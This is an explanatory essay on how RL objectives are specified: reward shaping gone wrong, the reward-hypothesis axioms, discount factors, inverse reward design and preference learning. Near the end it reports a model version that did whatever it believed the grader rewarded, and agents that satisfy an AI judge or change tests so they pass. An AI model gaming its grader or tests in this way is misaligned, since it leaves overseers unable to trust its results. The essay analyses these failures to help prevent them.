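Rewarding a method can do much more damage than the size of the reward suggests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows this with a three-state example that fits the warehouse well. Suppose the robot waits 100 steps on average for an order, holds the parcel for one step with a reward of −1, and then delivers it for a reward of 100. The designer changes the reward for holding a parcel from −1 to 5 because holding one brings the robot closer to delivery.

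| Behaviour | True reward per step | Reward per step with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver every parcel | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Pick up one parcel and keep it | −1 | 5 |

With the bonus, the best policy is to keep the parcel forever, even though this gives the lowest true average reward of any policy. The paper proves that mixing any fixed share of a state's long-term value into its reward has this effect, provided the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. The objective here is average reward, so the choice of γ does not cause the problem.

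### What a reward and a discount factor can express

A designer who knows the goal exactly may still be unable to write it as a reward function and a discount factor. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis claims that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences have to be like for this to be true. They consider preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They state five axioms:

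- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** replacing part of A and an equal part of B with the same third option doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
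- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, whichever histories they are.

The first four conditions are the classic ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They imply that every history h has a utility u(h) and that the designer prefers gambles with higher expected utility. The change in utility at each new step can already serve as a reward, but that reward may depend on everything that happened before.

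**The fifth axiom forces the discounted form:**

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

For example, suppose history A is better than history B by 10 units of utility, and the factor for a one-step wait is 0.9. If both histories begin with that wait, A is better by only 9. If the factor is 1, delay doesn't matter, so given two equally likely histories, the designer doesn't care which one the wait comes before.

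Pitis had reached a similar result in 2019 with seven axioms. He considers preferences over prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. His first four axioms play the same role as the first four above. Asymmetry rules out preferring A to B and B to A at once. Negative transitivity means that if A isn't better than B, and B isn't better than C, then A isn't better than C. Independence and continuity are as before. The other three concern planning:

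- **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions:** two policies that lead to the same behaviour from a state are equally good there, even if they differ in situations that never arise.
- **Dynamic consistency:** the plan the agent prefers for after an action is the same before and after it takes the action.
- **Horizon continuity:** following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following the first forever, as n grows.

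In this framework, the reward and discount come mainly from dynamic consistency, which means that the agent ranks all later plans, and all gambles between them, in the same order before and after an action. Two utility scales that agree on every gamble can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The constant is the reward for the action, and the factor is its discount. Horizon continuity then requires the discount factors to shrink values in the long run, although individual factors can exceed 1.

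Neither set of axioms requires the discount factor γ to be constant, so a constant γ is an additional assumption about the goal. The factor can depend on the state and the action. For example, a robot can have a factor of 0.9999 in an empty corridor and 0.99 when it speeds past a staircase.

Pitis also shows how far a constant γ can go. Let U*(s, a) be the true value of taking action a in state s and then following the best policy, and U*(s′) the value of the next state under that policy. For any γ below 1, the reward

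R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × E[U*(s′)]

makes the best policy optimal and gives it the right value. However, a designer who knew U* would hardly need to train an agent, and the ranking of the other policies can be wrong. In the cliff walk with three paths from the opening section, rewards fitted at γ = 0.9 give two of the paths values of −30 and −20, the reverse of the intended order. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so this ranking can decide what the agent ends up doing.

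### Goals that break the axioms

Some reasonable goals violate the axioms, including those that limit how often something may happen. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, a robot does each job either roughly or gently. A rough job earns 1 and scores −1 for safety, while a gentle job earns 0 and scores +1. The robot should earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above.

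| Plan | Earnings | Safety | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: half the jobs rough | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| B: all jobs rough | 1 | −1 | no |
| A half the time, otherwise gentle | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| B half the time, otherwise gentle | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

A is better than B, but when each is mixed equally with gentle work, B's mixture is better than A's. This violates the independence axiom, so no single reward function ranks all four plans correctly. The goal is still reasonable, but the written objective needs two lines, one for earnings and one for the limit.

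Dislike of risk causes a different problem because it can make the best choice depend on a reward already received, which violates the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, and its owner values the average total minus λ times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 has a value of 1.5 − 0.25λ. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so its value is 1, which is better when λ exceeds 2.

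Rules about consistency also violate it. A robot might be allowed to pass people always on the left or always on the right, but not to mix the two, so the value of passing on the left in one place depends on what it does elsewhere. In both cases the designer can fix the objective by adding the missing fact to the state, such as the first reward or the side the robot chose earlier.

### Two people with different discount factors

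Suppose Alice and Bob share a household robot and care about the same points, but Alice discounts by 0.9 per step and Bob by 0.99. The robot adds up their discounted returns.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points now | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 103 points after 1 step | 92.7 | 102.0 | 194.7 |
| 100 points after 50 steps | 0.5 | 60.5 | 61.0 |
| 103 points after 51 steps | 0.5 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

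The sum is higher for the earlier 100 points in the first pair and for the later 103 points in the second. No single fixed γ gives both choices, because the first requires 103γ < 100, so γ must be below 0.971, and the second requires γ to be above 0.971.

The robot's plan also changes over time. Its initial plan is to wait for the 103 points, but if it recalculates the returns at step 50, it takes the 100 points instead.

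*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which this goes badly wrong. An agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

- Always playing is worth 1.00.
- Always working is worth 3.00.
- Playing once and then always working is worth 3.20.
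- Playing twice and then always working is worth 3.18.

The agent therefore plays once and plans to work from then on. At the next step it faces the same choice, makes the same plan and plays again. It ends up always playing, the worst of the four.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. If the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values. Dynamic consistency then requires the combined discount factor to equal each individual's discount factor, which is impossible if individuals have different ones.

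The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one round of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The agent only has to remember one extra number per objective.

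But this consistency leaves Alice with less than 1% of the total weight after 50 steps, so Bob decides almost everything. She may object, since at step 50 she cares about the present as much as she did at the start. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the weights gradually drift back to their starting values, which makes decisions somewhat less consistent. Training can't determine whether Alice should keep her influence, because that is part of the intended goal.

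### Whether value should fade with time

Some people reject discounting as part of any goal. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Against discount rates*, accepts that interest, lost opportunities and the risk of disaster can make later benefits count for less in a calculation, but he objects to valuing the benefits themselves less because they come later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, sparing one person from torture today would be worth letting 168 people be tortured in a century. He also criticises AI designers who can't handle an infinite planning horizon and so give a system one of a thousand years, which would lead it to accept a catastrophe in year 1,001.

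Many economists would reply that people do prefer good things sooner. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, point out that both standard and behavioural economics allow discounting and treat only inconsistent discount rates as irrational. Kysar, a legal scholar, quotes Robert Hahn's version of this argument, that consumers aren't indifferent between a dollar's worth of a good today and a dollar's worth next year. He doesn't think this observed preference can justify discounting in decisions that affect later generations.

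The reply is convincing when the person who waits is also the person whose preferences count, as with a customer who wants a parcel today, but much weaker when the harm falls on other people. Either way, it doesn't support the values of γ that designers typically use. For a robot that acts once a second, a preference of 5% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.9999999984. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses 99% of its value in under eight minutes, so designers can defend that setting only as a training tool.

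### When a limited agent needs a different reward

A more practical objection is that the designer's own objective can work poorly as an agent's reward. Suppose a robot can plan only three steps ahead and the nearest parcel is ten steps away. If it is rewarded only for deliveries, every plan it can consider earns 0, so it has no basis for choosing a direction. With a small bonus for moving closer to the parcel, it finds the parcel and delivers more.

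In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto studied this question with animals in mind. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals respond to more immediate rewards, such as food. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, the designer can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

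This leads to the optimal reward problem. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, describe a designer who has an objective reward function for judging behaviour and can build a different reward function into the agent. The designer looks for

the reward R for which the behaviour of an agent guided by R scores highest on the objective reward.

This is a good argument against training on the written objective alone, but it assumes that a written objective exists. Without one, nobody could say that the bonus helped the robot, only that it changed what the robot did. The best R also depends on the agent's limits. If an upgrade lets the robot plan ten steps ahead, the bonus may become useless or harmful, while the number of parcels is still the right measure.

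### Treating the written reward as evidence

The most serious objection to stating the intended objective separately is that nobody can write the goal down completely. If the written objective leaves something out, committing to it before training also commits to the omission.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent treats the designer's written reward as evidence about the intended objective rather than as the objective itself. Designers usually have particular training situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence about what they want in those situations but poor evidence about what they want in others. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the key assumption that designers are likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour with high true value in the training environment.

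In the usual version of the inference, the probability that a designer with a given true goal writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(c × true value, in training, of the behaviour that the written reward produces),

where c measures how reliably the designer chooses. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true goal.

For example, suppose a designer chooses a reward that makes a robot avoid grass over one that would send it across five cells of grass. The robot initially assigns equal probability to each grass cell's true value being −1 or +1. With c = 1, a designer who dislikes grass would choose the first reward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%, while one who likes grass would choose it with probability 0.7%. Since the two values started out equally likely, the robot now assigns a 99.3% probability to grass being bad.

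Now suppose that lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10 per cell, and the training maps contain none. Whatever reward the designer writes, the robot's resulting behavior in training has the same true value in both cases, so the odds stay even. The robot therefore treats the written reward as uninformative about lava, even if the designer wrote 0 for it.

In the lava experiment in "Inverse Reward Design", the designer writes a reward for maps with grass, dirt paths and a target, and lava appears only in the test maps. A robot that takes the written reward literally has no reason to go around the lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often.

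This caution requires risk-averse planning as well as the inference, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the two. If a shortcut crosses two lava cells and saves three steps, each with a reward of −1, its expected gain is +3, because the possible lava rewards of −10 and +10 per cell cancel out. Only a robot that also considers the worst plausible case, a loss of 17, takes the detour. The same caution would make a robot avoid harmless things it hasn't seen before, such as a new carpet.

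Most of the rewards submitted in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment fit the assumption about designers, because they worked at least in the easy layout. For the five that failed even there, the method would lead the robot to wrong conclusions based on the designer's mistake, unless c is low enough to allow for such errors. The method also requires that the true goal be among those the robot considers, and that the robot be able to recognise lava as something new.

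### Learning the objective from people's choices

Another approach is to ask people to compare behaviours instead of writing a reward. In the common method that Van Roy describes, a person sees two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. The model assumes that

probability of choosing clip 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2))).

If the first clip contains 2 more units of reward than the second, people should choose it 88% of the time. The program adjusts its estimate of the reward function until the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible.

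However, people also judge a clip by what it will lead to. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People preferred clips in which the agent climbed, so the learned reward favoured being high on the ladder. The trained agent climbed to the top and stayed there.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that this can be as bad as a mistake made by hand. If people compare single steps and judge them by the long-term value of where they lead, the learned reward equals that value plus a constant. For the parcel robot above, this gives about 97 for holding a parcel, 99 for delivering one and 0 for waiting. A robot that keeps its parcel then earns a learned reward of about 97 per step, while its true reward is again −1.

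Van Roy describes a better model of choice, which adds the expected future value of each clip's last state to the rewards in the clip and learns both. When people prefer clips of climbing, the model can then attribute that preference to the key instead of the ladder. It still relies on people having roughly correct beliefs about the future.

### What the data can't determine

Even unlimited data may fit several reward functions equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which differences between reward functions each kind of data cannot reveal. They assume that people's mistakes follow the formula above, so people make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger.

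| Data | Can potential-based shaping go undetected? |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a slightly unreliable expert | yes |
| Comparisons of whole runs | yes, if the potential is the same in all starting states |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length | no |

A person's mistakes help show how much better one option is than another. Someone who picks the better option 73% of the time reveals a difference in value of 1, and someone who picks it 88% of the time reveals a difference of 2. If they never err, their choices reveal only which option is better. This works only if real mistakes follow the formula, which is a strong assumption.

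Short fragments seem to be the best data, but they are also the clips in which people are most likely to judge an action by its expected consequences. Whole runs show more of the actual outcome but don't determine the reward shaping, so changing the clip length alone can't solve both problems.

Undetected shaping is harmless as long as the designer uses the learned reward to find an optimal policy with the same γ. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that ambiguity is a problem only if the remaining candidates lead to different outcomes. Changing γ afterwards can make them do so. Suppose the learned reward contains the shaping term 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and an engineer then trains an agent with γ = 0.999. As on the four-position track, the mismatched discount factors leave an extra reward on every step, here −0.009Φ(s′). If Φ is −100 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0, the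 agent gets an extra 0.9 for every step on which it doesn't finish. With a true penalty of 0.5 per step and a true reward of 100 for finishing, it would get a higher return by never finishing. The engineer couldn't have detected this from the data, which fit Φ = −100 and Φ = 0 equally well. **A learned reward therefore depends on the discount factor used to learn it**, and an engineer who changes γ later should learn the reward again or check the result against a separate measure.

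### Written principles and hidden tests

For language models, developers can write the objective in ordinary language. Van Roy describes constitutional AI, a method published by Anthropic in 2022, in which people write the principles behind their choices and an AI model judges how well each behaviour follows them. This takes people much less effort than comparing long runs. People can read and dispute a principle such as "don't change the tests to make them pass" more easily than a number in a reward function.

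But once the AI judge's verdicts become the training signal, the written principles again both define success and train the agent. The agent learns to satisfy the judge, which may misapply a principle or miss a violation. If the same judge also does the final evaluation, its mistakes raise both the training reward and the evaluation score. The late version of o3 that did whatever it believed the grader rewarded would score well on such an evaluation.

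Some of the evaluation therefore has to stay out of training, just as SpecBench withholds some of its tests from coding agents. Hidden tests lose their value if developers repeatedly use them to choose between training runs, because this favours agents that happen to do well on those tests. Hidden tests also miss any requirement that nobody thought to specify.

For such gaps, Van Roy recommends that agents keep learning about the goal while they act, and ask when they are uncertain and the stakes are high. He gives the example of King Midas, who would have been better off if the genie had asked whether his wish included food. The designer can still fix the objective before each round of training and revise it between rounds. If the warehouse's owner discovers that the robot blocks a fire exit while it waits, the engineer adds a rule against this to the written objective and rescores the earlier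 robots. A robot trained at γ = 0.99 may now outscore one trained at γ = 0.999, although neither robot has changed.
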